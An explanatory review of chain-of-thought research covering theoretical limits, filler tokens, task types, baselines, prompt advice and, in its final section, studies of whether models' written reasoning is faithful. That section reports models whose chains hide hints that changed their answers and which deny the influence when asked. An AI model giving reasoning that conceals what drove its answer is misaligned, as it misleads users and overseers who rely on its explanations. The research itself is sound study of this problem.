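Those models also had more to learn from, because their training data included all the intermediate results. Li and colleagues therefore trained another set of models to predict the same intermediate results in a single pass, without feeding them back in as text. The new models still did badly, so the benefit came from writing the results and reading them back.

### What the proofs show

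Theorists study these limits by comparing a transformer to a circuit of simple logic gates. A single pass corresponds to a circuit with a fixed number of stages, although the number of gates in each stage can grow with the input. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve. The class NC¹ contains all of TC⁰ and allows the number of stages to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most theorists believe that some problems in NC¹, including the one with five cups, are outside TC⁰. Several of the results below assume this.

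Under that assumption, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length in one pass, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the length. The same holds for solving systems of linear equations. If the model writes out its steps, five layers of constant width are enough for arithmetic and four for equations. On each line, the model does one operation and copies the rest. For example, (2 + 3) × (6 − 4) becomes 5 × (6 − 4), then 5 × 2, then 10. The proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that every number fits in a single token.

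In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how a model's abilities grow with the number of steps it is allowed to write. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Steps allowed | If n is 1,000 | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | At most slightly more |
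| Proportional to n | about 1,000 | Any problem of tracking a fixed set of states, such as the five cups |
| Proportional to n² | about 1,000,000 | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | – | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal prove the gains by having the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each written token records what the machine changed in its memory at one step. To read a memory cell, the transformer looks up the most recent token that changed it. The proof uses an idealized form of attention (the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier ones) and a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers between layers. The limits in the table don't depend on these changes. They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number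 of steps would help, and they note that a very large number of passes would be impractical.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for models that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do. With T written steps, such a model can reproduce any circuit of T gates by writing one gate's output at each step. The proof stores the circuit's wiring in the codes that mark each token's position, so it may need a different model for every input length.

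These remain the main results. The 2026 overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* places essentially all known results for transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, and notes that a transformer with unlimited steps can simulate any Turing machine.

### What a model could compute and what it learns

The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, usually by constructing them, but training a real model may never find those weights, as Merrill and Sabharwal note about their own work. The negative results do apply to trained models, because if no weights can solve a problem in one pass, training can't find any that do.

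*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. The researchers trained small transformers on puzzles in which a series of moves takes an object through 60 possible states. For one puzzle, theory rules out beating chance on long inputs in a single pass. Models that wrote the state after every move solved it perfectly at every length tested, up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced these steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%).

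Without written steps, models with two layers could follow about eight moves, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110. Models with more layers can therefore follow more moves, but they still fail when the input is long enough.

Another of the puzzles has a solution that fits in one pass, but the models didn't learn it in training. At 128 moves, models that didn't write out steps got 25% right, the score they would get by working out the part of the answer that can be found by counting and guessing the rest.

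Training also failed when models wrote the state only after every few moves, and all of these models stayed at chance. He and colleagues take this as evidence that the chain has to grow with the input, but a chain with half as many steps also grows with the input. A four-layer model could follow about 30 moves in one pass when it was trained on the correct state at every position, so it should have been able to combine two or three. The models probably failed to learn how to do this.

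Transformers can learn to solve problems step by step if they train on enough worked solutions. Feng and colleagues gave small transformers a million examples of each of four tasks, including arithmetic and equations. Models with three layers learned to write nearly perfect solutions, some of them about 500 tokens long. Models trained to give only the answer mostly scored below 60%, even with five layers. Even when 30% of its training examples had a missing step and a wrong token, a model trained on worked solutions still got over 95% of arithmetic problems right.

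### Connecting facts that rarely appear together

The computational argument can't explain why steps would help with a question that needs only two facts. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, look for the reason in the training data. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages directly connect France with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "Paris" can use two associations that are common in its training data instead of one that is rare.

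In general, if A affects C only through B, then

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A)$$

Suppose A, B and C are each either on or off, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time. C then matches A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A model trained without examples of A and C together has no basis for estimating this directly, and might output 0.5. Going through B gives 0.82 if the model has learned both links exactly. Even if it has learned each link poorly, as 70% instead of 90%, it gets 0.58, which is still closer to the true value than 0.5.

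Prystawski and colleagues proved that this gap exists for a chain of variables when the training data contain only neighbouring pairs. They then trained transformers on artificial data about networks of 100 linked variables, with each example showing only some of them. The researchers asked the models to estimate one variable from another that had never appeared with it in training. Writing down intermediate variables first made the estimates more accurate, but only when the training examples had shown variables close together in the network. The models could choose useful intermediate variables themselves. Models that trained on these local examples and reasoned through steps also needed much less data than models trained on examples that showed every variable.

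On this account, steps would help even a model with unlimited layers, because its training data lack direct examples of the combination. Steps should stop helping once the data cover the combination. This probably explains part of the benefit on knowledge questions, but the experiments used small models and artificial variables, so they don't show how large that part is.

### When every step follows the same rule

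With few-shot prompting, the model also has to infer from the exemplars what to do at each step. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) treats a solution as a Markov chain, a series of states in which each state depends only on the one before and on a rule that may involve chance. It assumes that the model counts how often each state follows another in the exemplars, then picks the most frequent next state. An exemplar without steps shows only the first and last states, whereas one with T steps shows T transitions.

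If all T steps follow the same rule, each step is evidence about that rule, so the model needs roughly 1/T as many exemplars. This saving disappears when every step follows a different rule, because each exemplar then shows each rule only once.

The number of exemplars needed also depends on the margin, the gap in probability between the most likely next state and the runner-up. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number. Suppose there are two states and each step leads to the expected one 80% of the time, a margin of 0.6. After four such steps, the margin between the two possible end states is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. Learning from final answers alone would then take about 21 times as many exemplars as learning a single step. If all four steps follow the same rule, it would take about 86 times as many exemplars as learning from written steps. These figures ignore how often each state occurs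 in the exemplars.

Steps stop helping when the rules differ and at least one step is harder to learn than the overall result. Wang, Dong and Lei give a two-step case in which the smallest margin is 0.2 in a single step but 0.28 overall. Learning from the steps would then take about twice as many exemplars as learning from the final answers.

Tests of the theory used questions such as "Which is the third-largest city in the second-largest state?", where "largest" could mean population or area. With two to ten exemplars, writing the steps helped more when both parts of the question used the same measure. In artificial tasks, steps usually helped even when the rules differed, but they helped less than when the rules matched, and with some numbers of exemplars they didn't help at all. The theory covers learning from exemplars, so it doesn't explain why "Let's think step by step" works without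 any.

### Dots in place of steps

Wei and colleagues found that rows of dots didn't help LaMDA solve math problems, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that dots can help a model that has learned to use them. One of the paper's tasks, 3SUM, asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero, ignoring carried digits. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because their tens digits (1 + 7 + 2) and their units digits (0 + 3 + 7) both add up to 10, which leaves zero once the carried 1 is ignored.

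"Let's Think Dot by Dot" describes a four-layer transformer with 34 million weights, trained to answer either immediately or after a row of dots. With dots, it reached 100% accuracy on 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Models without dots failed on longer lists, even after five times as much training. On a second task, which involved pairs of disguised numbers, accuracy with dots was 94%.

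The dots work because a transformer computes something at every position, whatever token is there. In 3SUM, the model can use each dot to add one pair of items, and the next layer can check whether a third item completes the sum. A list of 12 items has 66 pairs, and the network can process them all at the same time. But the dots can't store a result for the next pass to build on, because they are fixed in advance. They add parallel computation but no sequential steps, so a transformer with any polynomial number of dots still can't solve problems outside TC⁰.

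The model also had trouble learning to use the dots. It succeeded when its training included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts, but not when later steps in those solutions depended on earlier ones, as they do in most human reasoning. That may be why Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, the commercial models that others had tested by 2024, gained nothing from filler.

Newer models gain a little from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots of filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy at adding two facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting from 1 to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about positions of letters, filler raised DeepSeek's score from 61% to 70%. Filler placed before the question did not help, which suggests the models use the extra positions to work on the question.

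### Content and length

If extra tokens can help whatever their content, longer chains of thought might be better just because they are longer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested this on GSM8K. They gave models the start of a correct solution, stopping before the last step so that the models couldn't copy the answer. One version averaged about 19 words. Another padded the same words with fluent but irrelevant text to about 119 words, and a third explained the reasoning in about 139 words.

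The short version alone raised accuracy by 5 to 73 percentage points over answering directly. The table shows the further effects, in percentage points.

| Model | Padding added to the short version | Fuller reasoning compared with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

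Padding had little effect, apart from a modest gain for Mistral, whereas more reasoning in a text of similar length helped every model. This is compatible with Pfau and colleagues' findings, because nobody had trained these models to use padding and word problems mostly consist of steps that depend on one another.

Someone else had written these solutions, and the models' own solutions might have affected them differently, so Wang and Reid also sampled many responses from each of 25 models and paired short and long ones that followed the same plan for the same problem. In each pair, the long response had at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the short one. On MATH problems, the long responses were 1.9 points more accurate for a family of small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. For the other reasoning models, they were 0.5 points less accurate. Where longer responses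 did better, the extra text more often included checks of the result. Restating or elaborating a step made no difference.

In another test, Wang and Reid cut models' own solutions from about 300 words to about 27 while keeping the calculations, and found no measurable loss of accuracy. Asking for the necessary steps and a check therefore makes more sense than asking for a long answer.

### Mathematics and symbolic problems gain most

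Wang, Dong and Lei developed their theory because chain of thought helps more on some tasks than on others. The broadest evidence for this difference comes from *To CoT or not to CoT?*, published in 2024. Sprague, Yin and colleagues collected results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published results, chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average gain was less than one point.

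The same division appears within MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, where chain of thought made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. Much of the benefit came from carrying it out, and a program solved the equations better than the model did.

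This pattern fits the computational argument well, because calculations have many small steps that depend on one another. It gives less support to the idea that written steps help by connecting scattered facts, because then they should also help with general-knowledge questions. Perhaps most questions in those tests ask for facts that models have already seen together. These scores come from models of 2024 and earlier, so the sizes of the gains are out of date. The difference between types of task is more likely to last, because it follows from how the problems are structured.

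### Tasks where steps lower accuracy

Writing steps can also make answers worse. In *Mind Your Step*, also from 2024, Liu, Geng and colleagues tested models on six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or explain themselves. Models did clearly worse with chain of thought on three of them: judging whether a string of letters follows a hidden pattern after seeing examples that do, recognizing a face among similar ones, and learning labels for a set of items when the obvious rule has exceptions. In the worst case, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o, which answered directly. Results on the other three were mixed.

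In the three tasks with clear losses, the pattern is hard to put into words. A model may write down a rule that is too simple and then follow it. If so, these tasks are the opposite of the coin problem, where the written state contains everything the next step needs.

The harm can come from the model relying on what it has written. When Wang and Reid replaced one correct step with a wrong one, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 5 to 20 points. On StrategyQA, the test of yes-or-no questions, models given a wrong step scored 9 to 34 points lower than they did with no steps at all. Wrong steps might be harder to recover from on everyday questions, which often have no calculation that would expose a mistake. Even when the reasoning was correct, two of the four models scored about four points lower on StrategyQA with the longest, most detailed version than with the shortest.

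### Problems larger than the examples

A person who has learned to stack four blocks in a given order can usually stack ten. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested whether exemplars teach language models such a general procedure. They used Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which the solver moves one block at a time to build a required stack. Chain-of-thought prompts helped two leading models of the time substantially only when the exemplars were very specific to the type of problem, and the benefit faded quickly as the stacks grew taller than those in the exemplars. Results were similar on larger versions of three other tasks from the chain-of-thought literature.

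Zhou and colleagues had found a similar decline on the last-letter puzzle as the word lists grew longer. By contrast, Feng and colleagues' small transformer still did well on expressions with 16 to 18 operations after training on up to 15. Its training data included many complete solutions, however, and the new problems were only slightly longer.

Part of the decline is expected even if a model has learned the right procedure. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will complete ten steps without error 82% of the time, but 50 steps only 36% of the time. The proofs assume that every step is correct. Stechly and colleagues' results also suggest that the models imitated the exemplars without learning a method that applies to any number of blocks.

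The scores from 2022 and 2024 are weak evidence of what current models can do, but some newer models have shown the same weakness. He and colleagues described their hardest puzzle to Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model from 2025, as a series of rotations of an object, and listed the effect of every rotation in the prompt. The model named the final position correctly 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With more than eight, it was right at most 7.5% of the time, even when it could finish its chain of thought. The small transformers trained on the puzzle had shown that one written step per rotation is enough to solve it at any of these lengths.

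## What the prompt adds to models that reason unasked

The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting is a model's accuracy when the prompt asks for steps minus its accuracy when it answers directly. In 2022 the direct accuracy was easy to measure, because models mostly wrote a bare answer unless the prompt led them to write steps. Many newer models write out steps without being asked, sometimes even when told not to. Their "direct" answers already include part of the benefit, so the measured difference shrinks even if the steps are as useful as before.

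### Small gains and less consistent answers

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. They asked each model every question 25 times with each of three prompts. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, another added "Think step by step," and the third contained only the question.

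In the five models without built-in reasoning, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy over the direct prompt by between 4.4 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini, a difference that could be due to chance) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Responses took 35% to 600% longer. Meincke and colleagues found that many recent models reasoned even when given only the question, and that the instruction had little effect on those models.

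The instruction also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that a model got right in all 25 trials rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell by 17.2 points, or 34 questions, for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even occasional errors sharply reduce this share. A model with 99.9% accuracy on a question has a 98% chance of getting all 25 trials right, but at 98% accuracy the chance is only 60%. A prompt can therefore raise the average by helping on hard questions while causing occasional errors on easy ones.

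The three reasoning models gained very little from the chain-of-thought prompt. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while responses took 20% to 80% longer. Asking for a direct answer doesn't switch off a model's built-in reasoning, so the comparison shows the effect of adding an instruction to that reasoning, not how much the reasoning itself is worth.

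### Reasoning when the prompt forbids it

Switching off a model's reasoning mode doesn't solve the problem either. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran six models with that mode off or at its minimum. A judge model checked whether the text around each answer contained at least one step of inference. The first two columns of numbers below cover all six models, and the accuracy columns cover the four on which every test could be run.

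| Type of question | Responses with reasoning, mode off | … and prompt forbids reasoning | Accuracy, mode off | … and prompt forbids reasoning | … and answer already begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended math | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

For the last column, the researchers began the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, then scored what the model put in it. Part of the 51-point fall on open-ended problems comes from this method, since some models left the box empty or corrected themselves too late. Using the prompt to tell the models not to reason avoids that problem, and their scores still fell by 12 points. Most of those responses still contained some reasoning, so removing it completely would probably have lowered scores further.

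How often a model reasons unasked depends on the form of the question as well as its difficulty. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice math questions as yes-or-no questions about a proposed answer. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B reasoned in 37% of its responses to the rewritten questions, down from 87% for the originals. Its accuracy stayed at about 78%, even though guessing is right more often on yes-or-no questions (half the time) than on multiple-choice ones.

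### Requested and forced baselines

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this distorts comparisons between models. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its direct answer. They call this kind of direct answer the requested baseline, because the researcher asks for it but doesn't enforce it. In their alternative, the forced baseline, they open the answer box in the model's reply and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

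One test problem asks what number to multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. A Qwen model asked for only the final answer wrote 84 tokens, including an explanation of reciprocals, and reached 3/2. When the researchers started the answer box in its response, the model filled in 10 × 3/2, which is wrong.

They ran 29 open-weight models, with up to 35 billion weights and any reasoning mode off, on GSM8K, MATH-500 (a subset of MATH) and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Each result is an average over 24 prompt templates. The share of requested answers longer than 16 tokens was 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A judge model found a reasoning step in 63% of the long GSM8K answers it read, and in about 1% of the short ones.

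The long answers were much more accurate than forced ones. On MATH-500 they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions and 46.9% with a chain-of-thought prompt. A model that often answers at length therefore has less left to gain from the prompt. Two invented models show how this can reverse a comparison:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with chain of thought | 90% | 90% |
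| Accuracy of forced answers | 40% | 30% |
| Share of requested answers with steps | 0% | 50% |
| Accuracy of requested answers | 40% | 60% |
| Gain over forced baseline | 50 points | 60 points |
| Gain over requested baseline | 50 points | 30 points |

Model B depends more on written steps, but by the requested baseline it appears to benefit less.

Changing the baseline reversed which model gained more in about a fifth of the pairs of real models (18% on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500). Changing the prompt template reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs. Many, but not all, of the reversed pairs had nearly equal gains. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains more than five points apart under both baselines, and 50 of those still changed order.

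The choice of baseline affects whether the old claim that larger models gain more from chain of thought holds up. Ariel and colleagues tested the claim on eight series of models, each from one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, it held for seven series with the requested baseline but only four with the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held for six with the requested baseline and all eight with the forced one.

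The prompt also affects how long the answers are. When it gave no instruction about showing working, nearly every GSM8K answer was long. When it told models not to show working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Five exemplars that gave only answers were more effective, cutting the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%. Wei and colleagues used exemplars of this kind for their 2022 baseline, so it may still be a fair test of direct answering on grade-school math.

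Forced answers are less sensitive to wording, but forcing can change a model's behaviour in other ways. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote out working when asked for an answer, yet its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.2% to 50.7% when the researchers forced an answer by opening the answer box for it. The forced baseline is better for estimating how much written steps contribute, while the baseline that only requests an answer is better for predicting results in a product that will ask for bare answers.

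### Correcting for unrequested steps

Researchers who have only one of the two gains can estimate the other. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, F its accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers, the accuracy of requested answers is

$$R=wC+(1-w)F$$

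Subtracting this from C gives

$$C-R=(1-w)(C-F)$$

For model B, this is 0.5 × 60 = 30 points, the gain in the table.

The correction worked well for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 MATH-500 problems, chain of thought added 2.7 points over the requested baseline and 16.0 over the forced one. When asked for only the answer, the model still gave a long response 79% of the time, so the corrected gain is 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The table shows the model's results on 100 questions from each test.

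| Test | Long requested answers | Gain over forced baseline | Corrected gain | Gain over requested baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 1% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Among the 406 possible pairs of the 29 smaller models, the correction reduced the number in the wrong order from 84 to 24 on MATH-500, but only from 83 to 48 on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

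It failed on HotpotQA, the held-out final test, where the number of pairs in the wrong order rose from 84 to 88. HotpotQA questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and many of the answers are long names. Long responses are therefore usually just long answers, and the judge found reasoning in only 20% of them. Chain of thought also added a median of only 0.7 points on this test, so tiny differences were enough to change the order.

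### Whether steps help and whether asking helps

A single "gain from chain of thought" combines two effects that the two baselines separate. The gain over forced answers estimates how much written steps help, and the gain over requested answers measures how much it helps to ask for them. A model can therefore benefit a lot from reasoning even when the prompt adds little. On MATH-500, written steps raised Qwen4-Max's score by about 16 points. Asking for them accounted for 2.7 of those points, and the model gained the other 13.3 even when the prompt asked for no working.

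Most people don't ask for a bare answer, so the relevant comparison for them is between the prompt and the plain question. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison on GSM8K with three small models from 2024. The exemplars in the table all include steps, and the figures for them are the best results from several settings.

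| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Exemplars from the dataset | Exemplars the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 | 84.4 |

The sentence added 2.3 points for Qwen and for Mathstral, which its developer trained for mathematics, and 14.1 for Llama, probably because Llama sometimes gives its answer first. In one problem about mixing drinks, Llama began with "16 liters", calculated the correct 15 a few sentences later, and then returned to 16. Wei and colleagues found that steps written after the answer don't help, so the instruction can help even a model that already writes a long response.

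Mathstral scored about ten points lower with exemplars from the dataset than with the plain question, but slightly higher with exemplars taken from its own solutions. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating someone else's style and format distracts a model that already has a good way of working. Some low scores with exemplars came from how the answers were extracted. With one exemplar, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's format, and 86.9% when the researchers had the model restate the final number from the same solutions.

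The gap between the two questions is even wider for a reasoning model. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across all prompts and temperatures, it was right in 23 of 312 attempts with its reasoning mode off and 172 of 312 with it on. The table shows how many of the 39 problems it solved with the mode on.

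| Temperature | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 21 | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| "Solve this step by step" | 21 | 21 | 20 | 23 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that developers should tune the prompt and the temperature together, and recommend the plain prompt at moderate temperatures. The evidence for this is weak because they sampled only one response per problem in each setting, so a difference of two or three problems could easily be chance. Over all four temperatures, the plain prompt led to 87 correct answers and the step-by-step prompt to 85. The instruction had no detectable effect in this experiment, although the reasoning mode made a very large difference.

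### Choosing a prompt in late 2026

With a current reasoning model, it is best to start by stating the task and the required form of answer clearly, without an instruction to think step by step. Model developers have given similar advice for some time. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to the o3 generation that the company now files under legacy material, advises against chain-of-thought prompts because these models already reason internally, and warns that such prompts can make results worse.

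Developers now control the amount of reasoning mainly through a setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning off, so developers choose a level of effort instead. Developers also have to remove any temperature setting when reasoning is on, so Salah and Muneer's advice can't apply to these models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes a similar effort setting for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, which always think. Since the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic has also rejected requests in which the developer has written the start of the model's final reply, so outside researchers can no longer use this method to measure a forced baseline on them.

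An old prompt can hurt a model's performance. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, an Anthropic article (Martin, 2026), lists "think step by step in a scratchpad" among the rituals that the company's strongest models don't need. In a customer support test, a scratchpad instruction clashed with Opus 5.5's built-in thinking, and on three tickets the model wrote a tool command inside its reasoning and never ran it. The test was small and run by the model's developer, but it is a reason to recheck inherited prompts after changing models.

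More effort isn't always worth paying for. Martin reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, at low effort and about 61% at maximum effort, while the cost per question rose from about $0.30 to $2.23. The final step to maximum effort cost 46% more and added about half a percentage point, a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

Asking for reasoning still makes sense when a model does little of it by default. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, as can many open models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*, OpenAI says prompts can push GPT-5.1 towards more careful reasoning in its non-reasoning mode. For complex problems on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic recommends raising the effort setting first, and adding a line such as "Think carefully through the problem before responding"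 only if effort has to stay low to save time.

When a model without built-in reasoning does a calculation, the prompt should ask for the working first and the answer on the last line, where a program can find it. Asking for only the answer may reduce performance, as Lei and colleagues found on open-ended problems. It barely reduced their models' performance on yes-or-no questions.

It can still help to give a model a procedure when the order of the steps matters. Anthropic recommends numbered instructions in such cases. OpenAI generally discourages step-by-step guidance for GPT-5.5 but makes the same exception. For example, a refund policy may require checking the purchase before issuing the money, however well the model reasons.

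Anyone who uses a prompt repeatedly should compare it with the plain question on a sample of real tasks, running each task several times. One run is not enough because, as Meincke and colleagues found, a prompt that raises a model's average performance can also make it occasionally fail tasks it used to get right every time.

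## Whether the written steps show how the answer was reached

Written steps can improve an answer without showing what determined it, even though they look like an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret models.

A chain can be readable, correct or faithful, and these are separate properties. It is readable if a person can follow it, correct if its steps are valid and lead to the right answer, and faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer. Suppose that 30% of households own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and a model is asked what share of all households own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. If the model copies 7.2% from an answer key in the prompt but gives "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072" as its reason, the chain is readable and correct but unfaithful.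 If the model misreads 24% as 20% and therefore answers 6%, the chain is faithful but incorrect.

Researchers have no direct record of what determined a model's answer, so they test indirectly whether the written steps reflect it. Some add a hint to the prompt and check whether the hint appears in the written steps. Others edit the steps and check whether the answer changes.

### Adding a hint

Turpin and colleagues added hints in 2023, using few-shot prompts that nudged models towards a particular answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, summarize the result: the answers followed the bias, but the chains gave other reasons and never referred to it. Later tests usually work like this:

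1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have a judge, usually another model, decide whether the chain acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

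Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The five kinds that added text to the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. The table also shows results from another way of judging the same responses.

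| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keyword search first |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

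One method uses a keyword search to accept any chain with a phrase such as "the professor said", and three model judges decide the remaining cases. The other asks Claude Sonnet 4 whether the chain relied on the hint. The two methods differ by 43 points when the hint is a professor's opinion, probably because many chains mention the professor and then present the answer as the model's own conclusion.

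Rates from different studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model could explain the difference.

Someone who sees only the final response learns much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains but only 28.6% of their final responses. Asking the model afterwards may not help either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers inserted text into models' reasoning. The text reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely acknowledged its influence when asked.

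### Incomplete or unfaithful

A chain that leaves out the hint may still show part of what determined the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete chain with an unfaithful one. They measured how much of a hint's effect passes through a chain that doesn't mention it. Let x be the original prompt, c the chain the model writes for it, and $x_h$ and $c_h$ the prompt and chain with the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are

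$$\text{direct}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

Suppose p is 0.1 with the original prompt and chain, 0.4 when only the prompt changes, and 0.5 when only the chain changes. The direct effect is then 0.3 and the indirect effect is 0.4. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The chains therefore helped produce the answers and were not just justifications added afterwards.

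Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint in at least one of 16 chains. For the other two small models, the chance stayed below 50%. Extra samples barely helped with less direct hints, such as tags in the prompt.

These results weaken the claim that silent chains, which don't mention the hint, are mere rationalizations. The practical problem remains, because a user normally reads one chain and wouldn't learn from it that the professor's opinion had mattered. The evidence is also imperfect, because the judge recognized only 31% of the chains that did mention the hint, so some chains counted as silent had mentioned it.

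### Changing the chain

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer every time. In another test, they put a mistake into one sentence and had the model continue from there. In one example, the television problem, they changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

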